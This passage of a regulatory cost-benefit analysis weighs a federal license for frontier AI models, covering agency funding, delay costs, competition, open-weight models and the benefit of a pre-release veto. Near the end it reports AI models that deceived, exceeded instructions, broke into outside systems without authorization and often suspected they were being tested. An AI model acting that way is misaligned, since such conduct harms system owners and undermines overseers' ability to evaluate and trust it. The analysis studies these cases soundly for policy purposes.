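A licensing law can set a standard without providing the money to apply it. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorization only allows Congress to provide money later. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI, but the administration requested $28 million for fiscal year 2027, up from $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and a House draft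 would cut them slightly further. The increase for CAISI would have to fit within that smaller total.

Under Circular A-4, the analyst has to predict the rule's effects, so the main estimate should use the funding the agency is likely to get. The analysis should treat higher funding as a separate case and count the extra spending as a cost. In the example, $15 million supports 13 reviews a year and a long-run mean of 12 months. If reviewers got the same share of $28 million, they could finish about 24 reviews a year and the mean would be one month. An agency that wants its rule approved has an incentive to present only the $28 million case.

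If the analyst thinks the two budgets are equally likely, the expected time is the average of 12 months and one month, or 6.5 months. Averaging the capacities first would give 18.5 reviews a year and an expected time of less than two months. That estimate is much too low because a shortage of reviewers adds far more delay than an equal surplus removes.

The benefit estimate has to assume the same funding as the cost estimate. An agency with that budget could not provide both the short waits of automatic approval and the protection of a full review. The estimates for testing and recall need the same check, because developers also have to wait for testers under that option. The analysis should attribute to the license only the delay beyond that wait.

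Congress could prevent a budget cut from turning into a ban on new models by including a clause that suspends the license requirement whenever the agency's funding falls below a set level. But the clause would also let a hostile Congress end licensing by cutting the agency's funding, without repealing the law. US drug law contains a related safeguard, which lets the FDA collect user fees only if Congress keeps its regular funding above a minimum.

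## The cost of delayed models

A licensing requirement bans each new model for as long as its review lasts. Circular A-4 defines the cost of banning a product as the lost consumer and producer surplus, "taking into account the mitigating effects of potential substitutes". Consumer surplus is the value that users get beyond what they pay, and producer surplus is what sellers earn beyond the cost of supply. While a finished model waits for a license, its future users keep working with the best model already on the market, so the cost of the wait is the difference in value between the two models, not the whole value of the new one.

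A developer's estimate of its own losses will usually overstate the cost of a delay to society. Suppose a two-month wait costs a company $3 billion in sales, and its customers spend $2.5 billion of that on rivals' models instead. Most of the lost sales are then a transfer to competitors.

### A wait that shifts the schedule

The inputs in this example are invented. Developers release 12 covered models a year, and each is worth $20 billion a year more to Americans than its predecessor. A release license holds every model for two months, the average time at an agency that can complete 18 reviews a year. If *N* is the number of releases a year, *v* the yearly value that each one adds and *d* the delay in years, then:

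yearly cost = *N* · *v* · *d* = 12 × $20 billion × 2/12 = $40 billion

The license delays 12 frontier models a year by two months each. Each model is worth $20 billion a year to the public, so each delay costs a sixth of that, or $3.3 billion, and the 12 delays together cost $40 billion. The total is the same when calculated from growth. The yearly value of frontier models would rise by $240 billion every year with or without the license, but the license would keep it two months behind, and two months of growth is $40 billion.

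Economists call this a level shift because the series of releases moves back once and then continues at its old pace. The public still bears the cost every year the license is in force. The cost is slightly lower only in the first year, at about $37 billion, because the gap takes two months to open.

Delaying one model costs much less than a twelfth of this. If a single model is delayed two months while its rivals launch on schedule, one of them releases a better model after a month, and the loss stops at $1.7 billion instead of reaching $3.3 billion. The government's holds on a few models in the summer of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to the cost of holding every model.

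### Two months of progress

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months. During a two-month wait for a license, they would grow by a factor of 2^(2/3.6), or about 1.47. If the newest model had a time horizon of 27 hours, the newest licensed model would have one of about 18 hours, or about 22 hours if the wait were one month.

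The ratio between time horizons is more reliable than the horizons in hours. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time were 10% too high or too low, the horizon would grow by between 42% and 53% in two months.

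But a model with a horizon 47% longer is not necessarily 47% more valuable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress on benchmarks also overstates progress in actual work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal use of AI and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

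An analyst can use the doubling time to describe what users would go without, but needs other evidence to put a price on it.

### A wait that slows the series

Requiring a license for training can do more damage than requiring one for release, because developers use each model to build the next. Under a release license, a developer can keep using its finished model internally while the agency reviews it. If the developer also needs permission to start training, and can't apply until its previous model is finished, every generation takes longer and the delays add up.

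Suppose, again with invented figures, that developing a new generation of models takes six months and that a one-month wait before training extends that to seven. Progress falls to six-sevenths of its old pace, and the yearly value of frontier models grows by about $206 billion a year instead of $240 billion.

| Loss during the year, $ billion (illustrative) | Two-month wait before release | One-month wait before each training run |
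|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 37 | 17 |
| Year 2 | 40 | 51 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 86 |
| Year 5 | 40 | 154 |

The training wait is half as long as the release wait but costs more from the second year on. The result depends heavily on how many years the analysis covers. The slower series costs about $430 billion over five years and about $1.7 trillion over ten, while the cost of the release wait only about doubles.

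These losses occur only if waiting for permission delays the developer's work. A developer that can apply while still testing its previous model may receive permission before it needs it. An agency could therefore avoid much of the loss by accepting early applications, even without shortening its reviews.

The example adds one month to each generation and assumes nothing else changes. The loss could be larger if better models make research faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration but cited no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic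 Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers must be getting. She uses a simple model in which the search for better algorithms depends equally on research labor and on computing power for experiments:

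pace of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power)

With computing power fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labor. Cotra thinks the true multiple at Anthropic may now be about ten, because better algorithms are only one source of progress and the easy discoveries run out. Anthropic staff informally estimate twelve.

Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, which would make any slowdown compound too. But because of the same square root, a short delay in access to a better model that cut effective research labor by 20% would slow discovery by only about 11%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it still plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit the feedback later on, in which case a late model would hold back its successors less. The evidence is too thin to include compounding in the main estimate, though an analyst could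 present it as a separate case.

### Is $20 billion a model plausible?

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much American adults would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average among users was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying these averages by 12 months and by the number of users gives an annual consumer surplus of $116 billion for July 2025 and $172 billion for March 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion in July 2026.

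A license would delay new models without taking away the old ones, so the increase in surplus matters more here than the total. Surplus rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026. If new models caused the whole increase and there were 12 of them, each added about $5.6 billion on average.

New models probably did not cause the whole increase. The number of users grew from 98 million to 115 million by March, and the older models might have attracted many of the newcomers anyway. Between March and July the average value per user fell slightly. Late adopters may value chatbots less and pull the average down, so the fall doesn't prove that the spring's new models were worthless to existing users.

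The totals also depend on a small group of enthusiasts. The median user in March wanted only $11.40 a month, and if everyone had given that answer, the surplus would have been $16 billion instead of $172 billion. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The Circular accepts both willingness to accept and willingness to pay as measures, but notes that economists tend to prefer willingness to pay.

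A second check on the example's assumption of $240 billion in new surplus a year is to compare it with revenue growth. Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), compared a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024 with about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI at four large companies. At that ratio of nearly 14 to 1, $240 billion of new surplus a year would correspond to about $17 billion of new revenue a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue alone rose by about $14 billion worldwide during 2025, so revenue growth does not rule the assumption out. But the ratio comes from a time when most people used free versions, and it should fall as more of them pay.

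The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure by multiplying the savings AI brings on individual tasks by those tasks' share of the economy. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* reports his result, a productivity gain of less than 0.66% over ten years. In an economy of about $31 trillion, that is at most $205 billion a year by the end of that period, or about $20 billion of new value each year from all models together. Acemoglu published this in 2025, when the best models could handle tasks of about an hour, and he gave little weight to new products or scientific discoveries.

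| Basis for the estimate | New value each year, $ billion | Value per release, $ billion | Yearly cost of a two-month wait, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative assumption | 240 | 20 | 40 |
| Growth in consumer surplus, 2025–2026 | 67 | 5.6 | 11 |
| Acemoglu's upper limit | 20 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The assumed $20 billion is therefore well above what either body of research supports directly. It is defensible only if AI is becoming valuable to businesses and scientists much faster than to households. The survey leaves out most of that value, and Acemoglu's estimate may be too old to capture it. An analyst should also run the comparison with the lower figures.

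### The value of faster review

If the delay were one month instead of two, the yearly cost in the example would fall from $40 billion to $20 billion. An agency could shorten the delay this much by raising its capacity from 18 reviews a year to 24, which would require another $4.2 million a year for reviewers. Each extra dollar would save the public almost $4,800. With Acemoglu's figures, the saving would still be $1.7 billion a year, about 400 times the cost of the extra reviewers.

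So the case for hiring more reviewers hardly depends on what a new model is worth. The example implies that delaying one model by one day costs about $55 million, far above the $1 million used to illustrate the baseline. With only enough reviewers for 13 reviews a year, the average wait would eventually reach 12 months, and the delays in the example would cost $240 billion a year.

Tests that take a fixed time would limit the saving. If the tests take six weeks, for example, adding staff would save at most $10 billion.

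### What makes delay cheaper or more expensive

Developers test their models before release anyway. If a two-month agency review overlaps with one month of those tests, it delays release by only one month, and the cost in the example halves. Some customers lose nothing from the delay. A hospital that plans to change its software next January will do so whether the new model comes out in June or August.

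A long wait can also keep a product from ever reaching the market. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites a petition that General Motors filed in January 2018 for permission to deploy a self-driving car without the usual controls. The car-safety regulator took 15 months just to ask for public comment. GM withdrew the petition in 2020, still without a decision, after unveiling a newer vehicle. An AI model could become obsolete far sooner, and its developer might then abandon the application. ICLE also objects to the FDA's traditional approval process for medical devices, because a diagnostic program that improves with experience may have to stay at its first, less accurate version until the agency reviews the change. A long licensing queue would impose the same kind of cost, because AI developers would hold back improvements while they waited.

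Household surveys would miss most gains in health and science. If a new model would help doctors prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a two-month delay would result in about 167 more deaths, a loss of $2.4 billion at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life. Scientific benefits take longer to arrive. If a model helps to discover a drug that reaches patients ten years later, patients still lose two months of its benefits, but at a 7% discount rate those benefits count for about half as much. If the $20 billion already includes such gains, adding them would count them twice.

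The same caution applies to idle computers. Their cost should be counted separately only if they would have done other useful work during the delay. A $10 billion cluster that wears out in five years loses about $330 million of its value in two months, but if the delay only postpones a training run, the lost output is the late model, and the cost of that is already included in the formula.

Foreign developers would need the same license to sell in the United States, but not elsewhere. American companies could lose foreign customers during the wait, and their lost profits count in the main total even though foreign users' losses do not. The effect on the technological lead depends on which license Congress chooses. If American models were six months ahead, a two-month wait before release would reduce the lead on the market to four months and leave it there. In the training example, American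 developers fall a month behind schedule every seven months, and a foreign rival that kept up its old pace would catch up in three and a half years. Some Americans would also switch to foreign models that anyone can download. Switching would reduce their losses but expose them to models that no US agency had reviewed.

Delay postpones harm as well. If each new model adds $4 billion a year in ordinary damage to people who don't use it, for example through more convincing fraud, its net value is $16 billion a year, and the two-month wait costs $32 billion a year instead of $40 billion. The analyst can subtract this damage from the cost of delay or count it as a benefit of the license, but not both. Delay also gives software companies more time to fix weaknesses before criminals get better tools, though the companies may need the delayed models to find those weaknesses.

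## The cost of fewer competitors

Circular A-4 contains a presumption against rules that control who may enter a market. An agency that wants such controls must meet "a particularly demanding burden of proof", as it must for price controls and sales quotas in competitive markets. The Circular makes an exception for controls that are "indispensable to protect health and safety", and cites the FAA's tests for commercial pilots as an example. In *OMB's Problematic Circular A-4 Rewrite*, written while OMB was drafting the 2023 replacement, Crews (2023) asked OMB to restore the presumption. The return to the 2003 text has restored it.

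### The health and safety exception

There is a good case for applying the exception to a frontier AI license. The worst harm would fall on people who never bought the model, so better information for buyers would not protect them. An order to withdraw a model cannot undo deaths or retrieve weights that users have already downloaded.

The counterargument depends on a license being "indispensable". Testing and recall would require the same tests against the same standard as a license, and a developer that saw an alarming result would usually fix the model before launch. An agency could hardly call a license indispensable if testing and recall prevented 95 of every 100 deaths that a license would prevent, but the claim would be much stronger if they prevented only 40.

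The pilot example supports a moderate reading of "indispensable." The government could let airlines choose their own pilots and ban dangerous ones after an incident, yet the Circular accepts testing pilots beforehand. The word therefore probably means that the alternatives would leave too much risk, even if they prevented some harm.

But the exception covers only health and safety. Anthropic's proposed bill defines catastrophe to include $1 billion in damage even if nobody is hurt, and an agency that justified a license mainly by financial losses would probably face the full burden of proof. Even an agency that qualified for the exception would have to weigh the license's incremental benefits against its incremental costs, including weaker competition.

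### How a license discourages entry

Some of the cost of an application is the same for a large company and a small one. ICLE argues that small firms cannot easily absorb fixed costs for lawyers and documents, and wants agencies to estimate how AI rules affect market entry. Suppose, for illustration, that an application costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of yearly sales for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. But both companies would also have to pay for most of the tests under the testing and recall option, so only the rest of the $20 million is an extra cost of licensing.

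Waiting also hurts a newcomer more, because an established developer keeps selling its old model during the review, while a startup may have nothing else to sell. A startup that spends $30 million a month would use up $60 million of its investors' money during a two-month review. It would use up $360 million during a 12-month review, which is the long-run average for an agency that can complete only 13 reviews a year.

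The chance that the agency will refuse a license makes it harder for a startup to raise money. Suppose investors put $500 million into a startup for two years and want an average return of 20% a year, or $720 million at the end. If the agency refuses one application in five and a refused model is worthless, an approved model has to return $900 million. A large company can pay for a new model out of its revenue and spread the risk over several applications.

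In a 2017 paper, Ariel Dora Stern studied market entry under an existing licensing system, the FDA's approval process for high-risk medical devices. The first company to bring a new type of device to the agency waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. Small firms were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the extra time, but reviews became shorter once the FDA published guidelines for the type of device. An AI agency could likewise reduce the burden on newcomers by publishing its criteria early.

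Evidence from banking suggests that a license is often not the main obstacle to new competitors. A new bank needs a charter, a license to enter the market. More than 100 banks a year opened from 1990 to 2008, but only seven opened in total from 2009 to 2013. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that low interest rates and weak demand would have caused at least three-quarters of the fall even if regulation had not changed.

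New rocket companies have also entered their market despite licensing. The FAA licenses launches to protect people on the ground, who never agreed to the risk, and protecting such people is also the main purpose of an AI license. ICLE credits the industry's growth to a 2004 law that barred the FAA from writing safety rules for space passengers until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. But most launches carry satellites, so the law had little to do with them, and the FAA kept its power to license launches throughout.

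There is more research on heavy compliance rules that do not require approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. One found that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that companies stored 26% less data, but that their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The review considers the size of the costs a less robust finding than their distribution, with small firms bearing them and large firms benefiting from the resulting concentration. An AI license would impose similar costs and also make firms wait for approval.

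Rules can also help newcomers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that common rulebooks can lower barriers to entry. It also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's view that Europe lags in technology mainly because of its capital markets, bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and labor laws. A hospital that would not trust an unknown developer might buy its model if a federal agency had approved it. Published results from independent testers could provide much of that reassurance without a license.

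### Rules that incumbents help to write

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for rules often shape them to keep out competitors. It says the risk of capture is greatest where technology changes fast, officials know less than the companies, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI.

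The informal approval system of 2026 already favors the large companies that have read its unpublished rules. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the rules. A formal rulemaking would be more open because an agency normally has to consider everyone's comments, though large companies would still have more lawyers and engineers to write comments.

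Critics mostly accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei has since proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called that plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor, has also warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly.

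Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Anthropic's June framework, described by Quartz (2026), partly supports this claim. It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. That would exempt most startups. But a challenger with $600 million in revenue would have the same duties as a company many times its size, and such a challenger is more likely than the exempt startups to threaten the leaders' market share. A rule that slows all frontier companies equally can also help the leader keep its position.

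The large companies do not agree on a license. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal cannot block a release, while the government could under Anthropic's. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five large developers and found varied proposals without clear rules. This disagreement makes a joint plan to shut out competitors less likely, but officials could still be captured later, after working with the same few applicants for years.

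*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests several remedies, including duties that increase with a model's capabilities, supervised trials for startups, free compliance software, and grants for academic and nonprofit developers. Grants would offset fixed costs fairly cheaply but would do little about license refusals or long reviews.

### Open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would find a license much harder to get than developers of closed models with the same abilities. A closed model can pass a safety test partly because its developer filters requests, watches for misuse and bans offenders. People who download an open-weight model can remove its filters and retrain it, so the agency would have to test what the model can do without any safeguards.

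The debate intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a lower price. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Google and OpenAI signed a few days later, but Anthropic did not. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the letter argues that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates "single points of failure", and that open weights let outside researchers find and fix weaknesses.

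Amodei said he had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. According to Quartz, he conceded that a ban "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition" but said this had never been his goal. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objects that Anthropic's preferred conditions would remove what makes open models useful. A release license raises the same problem, since a test that no open-weight model can pass effectively bans them all. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*).

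Sales figures understate what users of open models could lose. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that offers many models and handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models had about 80% of the use and cost about six times as much as open ones, so open models had about 20% of the use but only about 4% of the spending. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. Licensing would not take away models that people have already downloaded, so the loss would start small and grow as those models became outdated.

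Exempting open-weight models would avoid this cost, but it would also exempt the models that are hardest to recall. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor, or legal protection, for open-weight developers and notes that Chinese labs have become the world's default suppliers. If a license stopped American companies from publishing their best models, many users would probably turn to those labs, which would weaken both safety and American competition.

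### The cost of training and the threshold

Defenders of licensing reply that frontier training already costs so much that a license adds little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rules based on computing power burden few companies because only a few can afford frontier training runs. If training costs $1 billion, a $20 million application adds 2%, and investors who can fund the training can usually fund the application too.

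This answers the objection about fixed costs well, but it is weaker on refusals, because a developer that spends more on training loses more if the agency denies it a license. It also depends on the frontier staying expensive to reach, and Kimi K3 suggests that a company can get close to the frontier for less money.

A high threshold can exempt smaller firms. California's SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and Amodei has written that Anthropic supported this to protect startups. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), any useful threshold is a compromise between what ought to trigger scrutiny and what an agency can measure.

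The analyst has to use the same threshold for costs and benefits, and cannot assume both full protection and no burden on small firms.

### Higher prices

The inputs in this example are invented. American buyers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models, and weaker competition raises prices by 3%. The elasticity of demand is 1.5, which means that each 1% rise in price reduces purchases by 1.5%. Then:

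lost surplus ≈ ½ × 1.5 × 0.03² × $100 billion = $68 million a year

The price rise reduces purchases by 4.5%, or $4.5 billion at the old prices. Some of the buyers who drop out valued the model at barely more than the old price, so they lose almost nothing. Others would have stayed if the price had risen by slightly less than 3%, so they lose almost 3% of what they used to spend. The average loss is 1.5% of that spending, or about $68 million in total.

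The remaining buyers pay the sellers about $3 billion more. This is a transfer, which agencies should describe separately under the White House (2003) guidelines, but part of it can still become a cost. If foreigners own a fifth of the sellers' shares, about $600 million goes abroad, which counts as a cost because the main analysis covers only effects on Americans. Companies may also spend heavily on lobbying to win or keep the advantage.

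A 3% price rise is plausible if a license removes one competitor. In a standard economic model, *n* identical companies each decide how much to supply, and with an elasticity of *ε* the price is:

price = cost × *nε*/(*nε* − 1)

At an elasticity of 1.5, going from six companies to five raises the price by 2.6%, and going from five to four raises it by 4%. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured market concentration with an index that falls as sales spread over more companies. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five.

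The $68 million figure is calculated as if models sell at their running cost. If the price is already higher, each lost sale also destroys the existing margin, because the buyer valued the model at more than its running cost. If the margin is half the price, losing $4.5 billion of sales destroys another $2.25 billion of value.

| Existing margin, share of price (illustrative) | Yearly loss at elasticity 1.5, $ million | Yearly loss at elasticity 1.0, $ million |
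|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68 | 45 |
| 13% | 650 | 440 |
| 50% | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| 90% | 4,100 | 2,700 |

The 13% margin comes from the model, assuming five companies and an elasticity of 1.5. The 90% margin is roughly the upper limit based on the gap between closed and open prices, if open models sell at cost and closed ones cost no more to run. The true margin probably lies between them, since developers also have to recover the cost of training.

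Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above one, which favors the last column. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But that figure comes from comparing different models, and expensive models tend to be better, so it probably understates how much buyers would respond if one model's price rose.

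### The companies that never enter

A company that never enters the market can't improve on its rivals' models. In the worked example, the yearly value of frontier models grows by $240 billion every year. If weaker competition slowed that growth by 1%, the public would lose $1.2 billion in the first year and $30 billion over five years, because each year's shortfall adds to the last. The static loss of $68 million a year totals only $340 million over the same period. If yearly growth were $67 billion, as the household surveys imply, a 1% slowdown would still cost about $8 billion over five years.

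It is uncertain whether fewer competitors would slow progress, and economists have long disagreed about this in other industries. A company without rivals has less reason to replace a product that still sells well. But large profits pay for research, and rivals waste money when they train nearly identical models.

The AI market offers some evidence that entry matters. Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models and their developers, and attribute much of the growth in the number of models and developers to open-source entrants. Du found that the price of using models has fallen about 600-fold since 2020, and that around May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of faster price cuts. But the prices of flagship models, the ones a license would cover, show almost no steady decline. Users may get most of the benefit of competition later, when other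 companies copy last year's best model and sell it cheaply.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, argues that governments should care more about wide adoption of AI than about low barriers to developing advanced systems, since users may capture most of the value. It attributes this partly to competition among developers, which holds down prices. A license that reduced competition would therefore weaken the argument.

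An analyst could reasonably put the price effect in the main estimate and test slowdowns of 0%, 1% and 5% separately. In the worked example, a 5% slowdown loses $150 billion over five years, compared with $197 billion for a two-month wait before release. These losses come on top of the cost of delay, which assumes that the same companies keep releasing the same models. The incremental comparison should include only the slowdown that the license causes beyond what testing and recall would cause.

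## The benefit of stopping a dangerous model before harm

A license and a recall order can both take a dangerous model off the market. A veto before release therefore adds a benefit only if it prevents harm that would occur before a recall takes effect, or harm that a recall cannot stop because people have already downloaded the model's weights. For example, if criminals would need six months to do serious damage with a new model, and incident reports would lead the agency to recall it after three, the veto would add nothing.

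### The formula and a worked example

The yearly benefit of a veto is:

benefit = *D* × *c* × *q* × *L*

*D* is the number of dangerous models that developers would release in a year without the veto, and *c* is the share of them that the review catches. *q* is the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe before the agency can recall it, and *L* is the loss from that catastrophe.

The inputs below are invented and continue the worked example. Developers release 12 covered models a year and 2% are dangerous, so *D* is 0.24. The review catches 60% of these, each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe before recall, and the loss would be $10 trillion. Then:

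benefit = 0.24 × 60% × 5% × $10 trillion = $72 billion a year

In this example the agency stops 0.144 dangerous models a year, or about one every seven years. One in 20 of those would have caused a catastrophe, so the license prevents a catastrophe about once every 140 years. A loss of $10 trillion corresponds to about 750,000 deaths at $13 million each, or about 700,000 at the Department of Transportation's current figure of $14.2 million, and both numbers are lower than the number of Americans killed by Covid-19.

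The review also wrongly stops 10% of the safe models.

| Models a year (illustrative) | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 0.24 | 11.76 |
| Stopped | 0.144 | 1.18 |
| Approved | 0.096 | 10.58 |

About eight of every nine models that the agency stops are therefore safe. On these numbers, it would still be right to stop all nine, even though its record would look terrible. The average stop prevents about $55 billion of expected harm, while holding a model worth $20 billion a year for six months beyond the normal review costs $10 billion. The false stops cost about $12 billion a year.

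The $12 billion is probably too high, because a rival's better model could end the loss early. If that happened after a month, the yearly total would be about $2 billion. Using the higher figure biases the estimate slightly against the license.

The loss and the probability have to describe the same event. Anthropic's proposed bill counts $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe. An analyst who multiplied a 5% chance of such an event by $10 trillion would overstate the benefit 10,000-fold. With a loss of $1 billion, the benefit in the example is $7.2 million a year.

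The $10 trillion loss must also fall on Americans to count in full, because the 2003 Circular leaves harm abroad out of the main total. If the 750,000 deaths were spread worldwide in proportion to population, about 4% would be American and the benefit in the main total would be about $3 billion a year.

### Dangerous models that developers would release anyway

A model can have dangerous abilities and still be reasonably safe to release, so the 2% in the example counts only models that are dangerous with their safeguards in place. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI cleared it for release with stronger safeguards. If "dangerous" meant having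 such abilities, the share of dangerous models could soon be far above 2%, but each one would be less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Later that month, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions. However dangerous the model was, it doesn't belong in *D*, because OpenAI chose not to release it even though no license was required.

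This case weakens the argument for choosing a veto instead of testing and recall. Both options require the same tests, so the veto matters only when a developer sees an alarming result and wants to launch anyway. If developers would voluntarily hold back half of the models that the review catches, the veto adds $36 billion a year in benefits instead of $72 billion. If they would hold back nine in ten, it adds $7.2 billion.

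One canceled launch is weak evidence of which of these is closer to the truth. The public learns about a model that a company shelves, but may never learn about a worrying result that a company accepts. A developer that is losing to a rival or running out of money may also be less careful than OpenAI was in September.

### How long a recall takes

The 5% chance depends on how quickly the agency can act. If the risk is constant for as long as a model stays available, then:

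*q* = 1 − e^(−*hT*)

where *h* is the yearly rate at which a dangerous model causes catastrophes and *T* is the number of years until withdrawal. A 5% chance over six months implies an *h* of about 0.10. The table keeps that rate and the other inputs of the example, and changes only the time to withdrawal.

| Time until withdrawal (illustrative) | Chance of catastrophe first | Benefit of the veto, $ billion a year |
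|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.2% | 3 |
| 1 month | 0.9% | 12 |
| 6 months | 5% | 72 |
| 1 year | 10% | 140 |
| 5 years | 40% | 580 |

A fast recall is therefore a close substitute for a veto. An agency that cut the time to withdrawal from six months to one month would get most of the license's benefit without delaying any safe model. But the agency can act fast only if it gets a warning. If the first warning is the catastrophe, *T* is the whole time the model would have stayed on the market.

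The evidence from 2026 on how fast people notice trouble is mixed. The government took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, but only because researchers at Amazon had reported a problem. Other warnings took much longer to take effect. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

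A Claude model at Anthropic gained unauthorized access to an outside system in January, and the company found out in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Neither company was looking for harm from a released model, and many more people would notice such harm. Still, a six-month recall time is not obviously pessimistic.

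The last row of the table is a rough guide to open-weight models. Five years is a guess at how long it takes for a model to become obsolete or for defenders to fix the weaknesses it exploits. The discount rate also matters more over this period, because a 7% rate reduces the value of harm in the fifth year by 29%, compared with almost nothing for harm within months of a launch.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Delaying the release of weights has option value because the developer can publish them later but can't take them back once they are published. In a comment on the 2023 draft of Circular A-4, the research group LawAI called the draft's guidance on irreversible outcomes inadequate and asked OMB to explain how agencies should value such options. The 2003 text is also brief on this. An analyst can include either the option value or the larger chance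 of catastrophe in the table, but including both would count the same harm twice.

### Whether tests can catch a dangerous model

To catch 60% of dangerous models, a review has to work on models that often suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

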